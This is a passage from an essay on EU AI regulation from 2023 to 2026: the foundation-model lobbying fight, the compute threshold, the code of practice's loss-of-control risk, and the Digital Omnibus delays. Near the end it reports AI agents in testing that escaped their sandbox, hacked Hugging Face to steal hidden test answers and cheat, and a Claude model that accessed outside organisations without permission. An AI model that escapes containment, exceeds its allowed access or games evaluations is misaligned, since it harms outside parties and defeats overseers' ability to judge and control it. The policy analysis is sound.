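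Their most striking figure was that a company with 50 employees might pay over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market under the Act. But the company selling the product bears that cost, and exempting the model's developer would not lower it. An exemption could well raise the cost, since the smaller company would have to check a model it had not built. For this reason, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized businesses, wanted rules for the models.

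The three countries have almost half of the EU's population and needed only one more government to block legislation in the Council. Parliament could also block a text, and it rejected the joint paper. By 21 November, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), neither side could expect to get its way. Parliament's elections the following June added to the pressure, because a bill that failed in December would probably have had to wait at least another year.

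### The same rule for different reasons

The Digital Humanism Initiative answered with *A Public Statement on the EU AI Act*, whose six named authors were Carlo Ghezzi, Sabine Köszegi, Jeff Kramer, George Metakides, Joseph Sifakis and Hannes Werthner. Köszegi had served on the Expert Group, and Sifakis had signed the statement on extinction six months earlier. The six compared the Act to the laws that made food, medicine and aviation safer. Without enforceable rules for foundation models, they wrote, Europe would depend on a few powerful companies to regulate themselves. Self-regulation had "failed democratic societies when social media were nascent", and they believed it would fail again "for the same reasons".

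They did not name these reasons, which are easy to supply: a platform earns money from attention, whatever attracts it, and nobody outside the company can check what it does. Defenders of the joint paper could reply that social networks are applications, which the three governments were willing to regulate. The failure of self-regulation on Facebook does not by itself show that the law should also cover the model underneath a product. To show that, the Initiative needed an argument about how faults in a model spread, and its statement contains none.

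The statement's last sentence is also confused. It supports the Act "as proposed by the European Commission and supported by the European Parliament", but the Commission had proposed almost nothing on foundation models. Parliament had added the duties that the statement was defending.

In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute argued that foundation models are products because companies already sell access to them. It said that if a model's training data is biased, everything built on the model will tend to discriminate, whatever later developers do. It also warned that a model may give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens, and said that tests for cybersecurity and predictability have to start with the model itself. The institute also responded to the comparison of AI with a hammer, which no designer can make safe against a violent owner. It replied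 that people say the same about guns, but that limits on a technology's design and distribution reduce the harm it can do, even in the wrong hands.

Like the Initiative, the institute used social media as evidence, but its example was more precise. It pointed out that X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation and the Commission could not stop it. The institute also dismissed the data sheets in the joint paper because developers would be assessing their own work.

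In this argument, the institute wrote about bias, small businesses and democratic decisions passing into private hands, all subjects a digital humanist could have chosen. It left out extinction and loss of control. Other groups raised such risks directly. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* answered the three governments by warning of possible loss of control and systems that outsmart humans. The institute may have judged that such warnings would not move a finance or industry minister in Paris or Berlin, but its choice of arguments also shows how much common ground digital humanists and people worried about existential risk had on the rule.

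On 26 November, Luciano Floridi and Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini gave other reasons for passing the Act in an open letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz, the leaders of France, Italy and Germany. The AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that companies that write their own rules may put profit before safety, that a patchwork of codes would cost business more than a single law, and that Europe would lose its lead in regulation. Virginia Dignum also signed the letter. She and Floridi had reportedly threatened to leave the Expert Group if its guidelines kept their passage on long-term risks. They now wanted the same law as the Future of Life Institute, for reasons that did not depend on agreeing with it about superintelligence.

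Baracchi Bonvicini (2023), in *The fight for the AI Act*, called the governments' turn a "brazen attack on our democracy", because an elected Parliament had worked on the rules for a long time and lobbyists were undoing them at the end. The charge is overstated, since the governments in the Council are elected too and the treaties give them an equal say with Parliament. It is fairer as a complaint about the secrecy of trilogues.

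The supporters disagreed about which models the rule should cover. The AI Now group wanted it to cover as many general-purpose systems as possible. Daniel Privitera, who headed KIRA, a German centre on AI risks, told Table.Media that strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. A mediocre model may discriminate more than an excellent one, so people worried about biased hiring software have little reason to exempt it, while people worried about weapons or loss of control can. The Initiative supported Parliament's version, which put it closer to the AI Now group.

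### Staff, money and access

The campaigners had very different means, and their declared figures are only roughly comparable:

| | Resources | Methods and access in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | €113 million in yearly EU lobbying budgets, on all subjects; 699 full-time lobbyists | Detailed amendments to the bill; 84 of senior Commission officials' 97 meetings on AI, counting all industry |
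| Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Mistral had 22 employees | Dinner with Macron for Mistral; 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries for Aleph Alpha |
| Future of Life Institute | More than 20 staff in the US and Europe | Newsletter with over 41,000 subscribers, articles, comparison of drafts |
| The Future Society, a non-profit | €2 million for all its work; four part-time lobbyists, equal to two full-time | Policy memos, events; three calls with commissioners' staff about the Act in October and November |
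| AI4People Institute | A Brussels institute with well-known academics | Letter to the leaders of France, Germany and Italy, copied to the negotiators |
| Digital Humanism Initiative | A university network | Public statement, open for signature online |

The figures for the industry's spending and meetings come from Corporate Europe Observatory. The number of lobbyists comes from Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, which gives a more recent figure of €151 million for the budgets. Even if The Future Society had spent all its money in Brussels, the industry would have outspent it by more than fifty to one. The industry's money paid for more detailed lobbying than anyone else could match. Meta sent governments a 134-page document in the four-column format of the trilogue, with its own wording in the column for the compromise.

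The AI safety side had little money by this standard, but it was better organised for lobbying than the digital humanists. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) records that the group held calls with commissioners' staff on 23 and 30 November, during the deadlock, and received €365,000 from the Future of Life Institute, about 18% of its budget for the year. The institute also lobbied in its own name. Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's register, lists regulating general-purpose models as the institute's aim for the Act, and a later entry (Lobbyregister 2026) mentions occasional events and direct meetings with politicians. So when the institute complained about lobbying, it was objecting not to the practice itself but to the other side's aims and far greater access.

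The Initiative asked people to sign its statement and pass it on. TU Wien CAIML's *Public Statement on the EU AI Act* made the same appeal but was slightly blunter, stating that the models' guardrails risked becoming "totally unenforceable". Such a statement can show officials that respected computer scientists support a law, but it does not help a negotiator who needs wording for a particular article by the next morning. The industry could offer that wording, as could the safety groups on a smaller scale.

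Only the safety side used a poll. Control AI, a campaign group, commissioned YouGov to survey people in the four largest EU countries. Davies, in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, reports that more than two thirds supported regulating foundation models and that over 80% wanted the companies that create AI models to be liable for damage. The Future of Life Institute's *Save the EU AI Act* said that "over 80%" of those polled opposed the three governments' position. By Davies's account, that figure came from the question about liability, and few respondents can have had a view on a Council working paper. The finding that more than two thirds supported regulation was still useful to show three elected leaders.

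Corporate Europe Observatory's study also complicates the division into two camps. It repeats the distraction argument and adds that talk of existential risk got companies access to politicians. But a few pages earlier, it draws on research by The Future Society for the observation that developers warn of great dangers and race to build the dangerous models anyway. The Future Society is partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, which is best known for its work on existential risk.

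### The deal of 8 December

The decisive trilogue began on 6 December. After 22 hours, the negotiators had provisional terms on general-purpose models but still disagreed, mainly about police use of AI, such as identifying people by their faces in public, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* (2023). They finished late on 8 December. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the Act, put the whole session at 37 hours in *The European AI Act is here!* (2023).

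The deal put binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model:

- keep technical documentation of the model, its training and its tests
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its limits and obey the law
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the models carry systemic risk, but must still meet the two duties on copyright and training content. A code of practice explains how to comply.

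The negotiators defined systemic risk as risk that is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and serious enough to affect the EU market and public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Their examples include damage to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content, which were the Initiative's concerns in July. They also include easier weapons development, problems of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The last example resembles the danger of an AI that builds its own successors, which the Expert Group had cut from its guidelines in 2019.

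### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (additions and multiplications). A common estimate of the total is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it.

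Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would come to about 6.6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

The second calculation points to the main objection, which is that developers keep learning how to get more out of a smaller model, with better data or longer training, so a model under the threshold may be more capable than an older one above it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* concludes that any such threshold will "decay over time". The threshold also misses abilities that come from outside training. A company can let a finished model calculate for longer before it answers, or connect it to other software, without adding to the training total. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining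 Frontier* (2025) points out that the Act's provisions cover models and not AI systems in general.

The computing threshold looks arbitrary. Negotiators discussed values from 10²¹ to 10²⁶, a 100,000-fold range. A prominent paper of July 2023 had suggested 10²⁶ as a simple sign that a model might have dangerous capabilities, and the EU chose 10²⁵, a tenth of that, without making clear what risk begins there. DIGITALEUROPE went further and wrote that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable". This objection applies to any upper tier, but it is weaker against one defined by computing, which a developer can measure.

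The definition behind the threshold limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced models, yet most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4, including bias and disinformation, had already appeared in smaller models. A strict reading of the definition could therefore exclude much of what digital humanists worry about from the upper tier, even though the examples in the Act's text include those concerns.

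The best defence of the threshold is that it is only a starting point for classifying models. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size. The Commission can put a smaller model in the upper tier because of its test results or number of users, and can change the threshold by delegated act. A developer can also estimate the figure before training begins, when it is still easy to plan for the duties. Benchmarks, the obvious alternative, require access to the model, cost money to run and give uncertain results. Since training at this scale is very expensive, the threshold spares most small companies. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) wrote that only GPT-4 met it in March 2024.

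The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* criticises the criteria as vague and notes that the Commission alone applies them and can adapt them. This flexibility means that a company below the threshold cannot be sure it will stay in the lower tier. That uncertainty seems acceptable if the Commission uses its discretion, but if it relies on the threshold alone, the higher tier will gradually come to include the wrong models.

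### Who changed the text?

Industry's influence on the three governments is fairly easy to trace. Aleph Alpha told the German government that the law should regulate applications rather than models, and the government adopted this position. Stanislas Polu, who founded another French start-up, wrote after the dinner with Macron that the president had made an announcement based on something Polu had said the week before. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two start-ups "tipped the scales" and that the deal removed most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, such as checks on fundamental rights. Mistral's director, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable".

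The conclusion goes a little too far, because the governments had asked for a code of conduct with no sanctions at first and got a law with fines. They did win a much lighter version of the law for all but the largest models. The argument about European champions became weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company.

The simplest explanation for why any duties survived is that Parliament refused to give way. Negotiators had discussed tiers in October, before any of the letters, so the campaigners did not invent the compromise in November. The final version combined ideas from Parliament and the Council with the structure of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which also sets general duties for all platforms and stricter ones for the largest. The AI Act therefore did reflect the lesson of social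 media, but officials who knew the platform law could have drawn that lesson without reading the Initiative's statement.

The AI safety community has a better claim to credit for one part of the text, the regulation of models by the computing used to train them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits the Center for AI Governance with suggesting this approach, and the July 2023 paper linked training compute to dangerous capabilities. Both ideas belong to research on extreme risks. The Future Society also had calls with commissioners' staff at the right moment, but the register lists only the subject of the calls, not what anyone asked for or whether the Commission listened.

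Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who drafted the 2021 proposal, gives more weight to the fears of that spring. In a 2025 interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, summarised in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he blamed the rules for general-purpose models on "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios" after ChatGPT. The summary also mentions the pause letter and a September 2023 speech in which Commission president Ursula von der Leyen warned of extinction. Mazzini witnessed these events, but he also criticises what others added to his draft. The Council and Parliament had both taken up general-purpose AI by the summer of 2022, before either ChatGPT or the letter. Fear of catastrophe therefore cannot explain why the EU began to regulate these models, though it may well explain why the most capable ones got their own tier.

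There is no comparable trace of the Initiative's statement. It appeared late, proposed no wording and supported a position that Parliament already held. Parliament had tried to bind foundation models to six of the Expert Group's requirements. This was the part of its position closest to digital humanism, but it ended up in a recital without legal force.

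## The EU code of practice and its first tests, 2025–2026

The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it leaves the method to a code of practice. Thirteen experts wrote the code between October 2024 and July 2025. It requires every such company to examine the risk of loss of control, but not the risk of discrimination. A year later, AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations, which gave the European Commission its first occasion to enforce the rules.

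### Who wrote the code

The Commission's AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs, who could have no financial interest in the outcome. In 2019, by contrast, companies and their lobbying associations had held about half the seats in the Expert Group. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on assessing risks. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the work on transparency and copyright.

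Several vice-chairs came from the AI safety community. Markus Anderljung was first author of the July 2023 paper that linked training compute to dangerous capabilities. Daniel Privitera had argued during the fight over foundation models that strict rules should cover only the strongest. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar co-founded Britain's AI Security Institute and Alexander Zacherl joined it very early.

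The chairs published three drafts and asked for comments on each. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) records 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that build the models. More than 1,000 stakeholders contributed in all, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months after the deadline in the AI Act.

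There is little evidence that digital humanists took part in this process. None of the Vienna Manifesto's 32 authors was a chair or vice-chair, and no comment by the Digital Humanism Initiative on the drafts is known, although individual digital humanists may well have been among the 1,000 participants. Schaake was probably closest to them in outlook, since her book *The Tech Coup* (2024) is about the power technology companies have taken from democracies. Virginia Dignum, formerly of the Expert Group, co-founded the Dutch institute ALLAI, which published an analysis of the code after it was finished.

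The Initiative had campaigned in 2023 for binding rules on these models, and the code largely determined what the rules would require in practice. It was probably absent because, unlike the safety groups, it lacked the staff to comment on three long technical drafts.

### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed the code in the summer of 2025. So did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies that France and Germany had tried to shield from such rules in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, which still applies to the company.

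### From identifying a risk to reporting it

The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and the chairs assumed that this would mean 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official text, along with a statement by the responsible chairs. A company that has signed and wants to release a new model goes through six steps:

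1. It writes a framework that defines levels of risk, describes the safeguards each level requires, and estimates when its models will reach the next level.
2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory. It must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and work out scenarios for each risk it finds.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
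4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case, for example, the tests underestimated the model.
5. If they are not, it holds the model back or restricts it, adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.
6. It reports to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale, giving its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

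After releasing a model, the company must normally give independent evaluators free access to it, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed.

The four compulsory risks are:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, for example if a model makes it much easier to build such weapons.
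- **Loss of control**, defined as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence**, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation**, in which a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The possible causes of a loss of control include deception, self-replication, the pursuit of power and resistance to goal changes. These resemble the behaviours Bostrom predicted in his instrumental convergence thesis. The chairs also named AI models among the possible "insider threats" to a company's security, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies.

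Companies must report a serious incident within two days if their model has contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death, and within fifteen for serious harm to health or a violation of fundamental rights.

The main weakness is in the fourth step, where the company sets its own levels of acceptable risk and judges its own model against them. The 2019 ethics guidelines gave organisations similar discretion over trade-offs. But the code requires the company to define, for each compulsory risk, at least one measurable level that its model has not yet reached, so it commits in advance to what would count as alarming. It must also justify its decision to an authority that can demand evidence and, since August 2026, impose fines.

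### How discrimination left the list

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) listed six risks that every company would have to treat as systemic, including large-scale discrimination. Discrimination was still on the list in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and colleagues, 2025) but was gone by the third draft. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the third draft, and it names only the four risks that are in the final text.

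| | Risks every company must assess | Other risks to rights and democracy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Companies may add some, such as mass surveillance |
| Second draft | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight (including automated AI research), manipulation, discrimination | Companies must consider them |
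| Third draft | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation | Optional |
| Final text | The same four | Companies must look for them, but need to act only on those that count as systemic |

The revisions kept more about democracy than about equality. The first two drafts gave election interference as an example of manipulation, and the final definition still mentions harm to democratic processes. This covers much of what the Digital Humanism Initiative had warned about in July 2023. The final list of other risks to look for includes privacy, discrimination, the environment and the concentration of power, which is one of the movement's oldest concerns. The corresponding lists in the first two drafts included "human agency", part of the Expert Group's first requirement in 2019, but the final list does not.

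### The protests and the chairs' reasons

The third draft provoked the strongest protests. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including the rapporteur Brando Benifei, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. They complained that the draft had suddenly made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and said it was undemocratic to use a code to narrow an agreed law. The European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, made a similar objection. Reporters Without Borders left the process because it saw no real protection for reliable information.

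The chairs based their choice on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. In their July 2025 statement, they described the core of that definition as risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model must be very good at biology to help a terrorist design a virus, but a small, mediocre model can sort job applicants by ethnicity. In the second draft, the chairs had also asked whether the company that builds a model can assess the risk, which is difficult when the harm depends on how an employer or a bank uses the model.

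This is a fair reading of the law, but it keeps most risks to rights from counting as systemic. Under the code, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and growth with the number of users is only a contributing feature. Discrimination is dangerous mainly because its harm grows with the number of users. The chairs' second draft had given the example of a model that passes illegal patterns of discrimination to many products built on it. A slight bias in a model that half of Europe's employers use could affect more people than a severe bias in one company's software, even if the model is no more capable than its competitors.

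The chairs also did not apply the test equally strictly to every risk. Kapoor and Narayanan found that most of the deceptive election fakes of 2024 would have been cheap to make without AI, so manipulation does not obviously depend on the most advanced models either. The chairs could answer that a very capable model might hold millions of persuasive personal conversations, which no video editor can do. That is plausible, but it relies on a forecast, while the case for including discrimination did not.

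The critics got part of what they wanted in the final text, which again required companies to look for risks to fundamental rights. But the companies make the initial decision about whether the risks they find are systemic, and they can conclude that they are not. The result will therefore depend on how closely the AI Office reads their reports.

### Had the priorities reversed since 2019?

The Expert Group's 2019 guidelines dealt mostly with rights, fairness and transparency, and mentioned self-improving AI only briefly in a footnote. The chairs of the 2025 code of practice made it compulsory to assess the risk of loss of control and moved discrimination to a list of examples. This change can look like a reversal of the EU's priorities.

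For the most capable models, that is largely correct. But the two texts had different purposes. The Expert Group wrote for everyone who develops or uses AI, including hospitals and banks, while the chairs wrote for perhaps fifteen companies. The AI Act protects rights mainly through other provisions, such as its bans and its rules for high-risk systems, which cover software that selects job applicants. If a code for model developers left such software to those provisions, people would still be protected, as long as the provisions applied.

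The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the rules for high-risk systems have been delayed until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So in 2026 a company can be fined for neglecting loss of control, while the main safeguards against discriminatory recruitment software do not yet apply. This delay did more than the code's chairs did to put loss of control ahead of discrimination.

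The Commission does not seem to regard rights as secondary. Its announcement lists "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four compulsory risks as examples of large-scale harm that the most advanced models might cause. This does not change the code, but it suggests that a company would be unwise to treat the search for such threats as a formality.

The reversal also concerned loss of control, which is a much broader idea than extinction. The code's definition covers a system that nobody can shut down, whether for an afternoon or forever. Officials who think the risk of extinction is negligible could therefore accept it, and events in 2026 soon gave them a reason to do so.

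### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but they used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Next Web, OpenAI called the breach unprecedented. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, had first suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attack was so sophisticated.

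The Next Web also reported that the aim was to cheat on the test by stealing its hidden answers. Companies rely on such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, so agents that cheat on them undermine the third step of the code's procedure.

Anthropic disclosed a similar failure that summer. One of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

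### The Commission's first questions

The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but, as Tech Policy Press explained, the Commission could not investigate violations or impose fines until 2 August 2026, days after the first reports of the break-in. It began with a broad inquiry, and by 26 August it had sent questions about safety, security and training to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

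The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it found the documents they had voluntarily handed over insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission asked providers of advanced models, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

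Virkkunen confirmed in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had started to enforce the rules. She said that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," a statement that would fit the views of both the Vienna Manifesto and AI safety campaigners.

Five days earlier, the panel of 60 independent scientists that advises the AI Office had held a special meeting. According to the European Commission, they discussed incidents in which people lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Two former members of the Expert Group, Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz, now sit on the panel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chairs it. Bengio, Samwald and Anderljung are also members, but no one who wrote the manifesto is.

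On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has therefore accused neither company of breaking the law.

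The AI Office has fewer experts for this work than the chairs of the code wanted. In July 2025 they called for 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 to implement the AI Act as a whole. Agence Europe reported before the new powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission did follow the chairs' recommendation to open a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This may prove more useful than extra inspectors in cases like these, because employees usually learn of a failed test long before a regulator does.

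### Does the law cover a test?

The biggest legal obstacle is that both incidents happened during testing. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Legal experts have therefore questioned whether the Commission can act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape.

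The companies have a reasonable argument. Legislators wanted researchers to study dangerous behaviour without asking permission, and a company that tests a model for hacking skills in a closed environment is doing what safety researchers have long demanded. If every bad result led to a fine, companies would have a reason to test less.

The Commission has at least three possible answers. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", not only from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources apparently had this in mind when they said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face, but they ended up there, and it would be odd if an accidental experiment on outsiders kept an exemption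 that a planned one would lose.

The third answer depends on which models were involved. The Next Web reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, this was not pre-market testing. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) had warned researchers not to assume that the exceptions protected them.

The Commission seems to have the better case, at least for models already on sale. The argument about development is less certain, because it relies on one provision of the Act over another and no court has ruled on which prevails. Even if the Commission wins, it may be unable to fine a company for what happened in July, before its powers began. It could still require better containment in future.

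If the companies win, the law will have a serious gap, because a model can be dangerous before it goes on sale. The fear of losing control of AI has always been partly about what happens inside the laboratory. The code's signatories promised to manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but that promise is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the law.

### A loss of control, but a limited one

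By the code's definition, OpenAI lost control of its agents in one respect. It could not reliably direct them, since they left their assigned environment and attacked a company without being asked to. The incident refutes the view that loss of control is science fiction. It also supports the AI safety community's claim that a system can cause such a failure without hating anyone or wanting to rule, because these agents were apparently only seeking information about a test.

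The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. In the four-step argument for existential risk, it is evidence about ability and diverging aims. It bears only indirectly on resistance to correction, since agents that cheat on a test make it harder for people to judge them, which is different from preventing people from switching them off. It provides no evidence for the last step, irreversibility, because the owners of the computers the agents accessed could regain control. An argument for a permanent loss of human power would also have to show that agents would seek lasting power as well as a good score, and that they could keep it once people had noticed.

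This should not reassure sceptics much. The attack became known, but an agent better at hiding might have left nothing to investigate. The same behaviour would also be much more dangerous in a system that controlled a power grid than in one taking a test. These are reasons to expect worse accidents, but most of those accidents would fall far short of extinction.

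## Defending EU digital law against delay and US pressure, 2025–2026

Digital humanists had campaigned against delays like the one that keeps most of the AI Act from applying to recruitment software until December 2027. From February 2025, the Digital Humanism Initiative asked the EU to apply the whole Act in 2026 and to enforce its online platform laws despite American objections. The Initiative says it won the support of every party in a parliamentary committee. Eleven months later, Parliament voted to postpone the Act's largest set of duties.

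### The open letter and Petition 0710/2025

The campaign started with an open letter. Its signatories called the EU's digital rules possibly "one of the last lines of defence" worldwide against a combination of immense political and economic power. The text, in the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Digital Humanism presented the Open Letter on Wednesday 16 July 2025*, contains three demands:

1. The EU should fully enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms can use their power over competitors, and press ahead with the AI Act so that it applied in full in 2026.
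2. It should work with other countries and international organisations on common standards.
3. It should carry out the proposals for closer integration and more investment in two reports by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, as a condition of "digital sovereignty".

The list of supporters has 409 entries, including a test entry and several duplicates. Werthner, Lee, Nowotny, Nida-Rümelin, Virginia Dignum and a former vice-president of the European Parliament signed, as did Coeckelbergh and Adorni, who have both criticised the movement's philosophy. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute are not on the list. The clearest link to the AI safety side is Marc Rotenberg, who had also signed the pause letter in 2023.

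The Initiative then submitted the letter to the European Parliament as a petition. Parliament's petitions committee cannot amend a law, but it can question the Commission and refer a matter to other committees. The European Parliament's *Proyecto de orden del día* (2025) lists Petition 0710/2025 on the agenda for 16 July 2025. Erich Prem presented it. According to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Written response to our petition by the European Commission*, all parties supported the petition, and the committee forwarded it to the committees for international trade and for the internal market. It also kept the petition open, so it can return to the subject.

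In its reply of 8 September, reproduced in the European Parliament's *Notice to Members* (2025), the Commission agreed that the charge of censorship against the DSA was misleading. It pointed to 14 open proceedings under that law and to decisions against Apple and Meta under the DMA, and said that enforcement did not depend on trade talks with the United States. It was more careful about the AI Act, saying that its commitment to the Act's goals "remains unchanged" but not promising to keep the August 2026 deadline. Full application in 2026 was the petitioners' only demand with a date, and ten weeks after its reply the Commission proposed to move the deadline.

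### Digital sovereignty and American pressure

In September 2025, the Digital Humanism Initiative's *In Defense of Dignity and Independence* rejected the American administration's claim that EU rules restrict free speech and fair competition. It argued that the administration really objected to the rules because they restrict the power of American digital giants. It also blamed American pressure on individual countries for calls to deregulate within Europe.

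Digital sovereignty means that Europe can set its own rules for digital technology and does not depend on foreign companies or governments to keep its services running. For digital humanists, democratic control requires it, because a vote in Parliament has little effect if a foreign government can overturn the result by threatening tariffs. The Initiative insisted that it was defending more than Europe's interests, and named Brazil, South Korea and Canada among the countries that had used EU laws as a model.

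Sovereignty can also serve as an argument against regulation, and European companies used it that way against the AI Act in 2023. The reports by Letta and Draghi can likewise support either side. The signatories of the open letter supported the reports' proposals on integration and investment, but the Council traces its whole simplification programme back to them in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The AI safety community has a further reason for caution, since European investment in the most capable models could add another competitor to the race it fears.

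In Brussels on 24 November 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called for a rollback of EU technology rules, according to Petre (2025), in *European Parliament pushes back against Big Tech as it adopts child-safety blueprint*. The Commission had published its proposal five days earlier, so his visit cannot explain it, but earlier US pressure may have contributed. EAISF's *Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026) names US pressure as a cause, together with industry lobbying and the EU's own push for competitiveness.

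Much of the demand for delay and simplification came from within Europe. The EU's leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in Budapest in November 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. In June 2025 Poland, which then held the Council presidency, suggested that the EU "stop the clock" on the AI Act (see the references in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act*, 2025). A month later the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause (Newswav, *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*). The Initiative's September statement gives too little weight to this European pressure, since a campaign against Washington could not address the concerns of, for example, a German manufacturer that found the rules unclear.

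### What the Digital Omnibus changed

An omnibus is a bill that amends several laws at once. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), the Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 covered the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rules on cookies and the Data Act, with promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. Legislators separated the AI part and passed it quickly so that the new deadlines would take effect before the old deadline of 2 August 2026 (White & Case, 2026, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

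The result is the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). In early December 2026 the position is this:

| Subject | Before the omnibus | Now |
|---|---|---|
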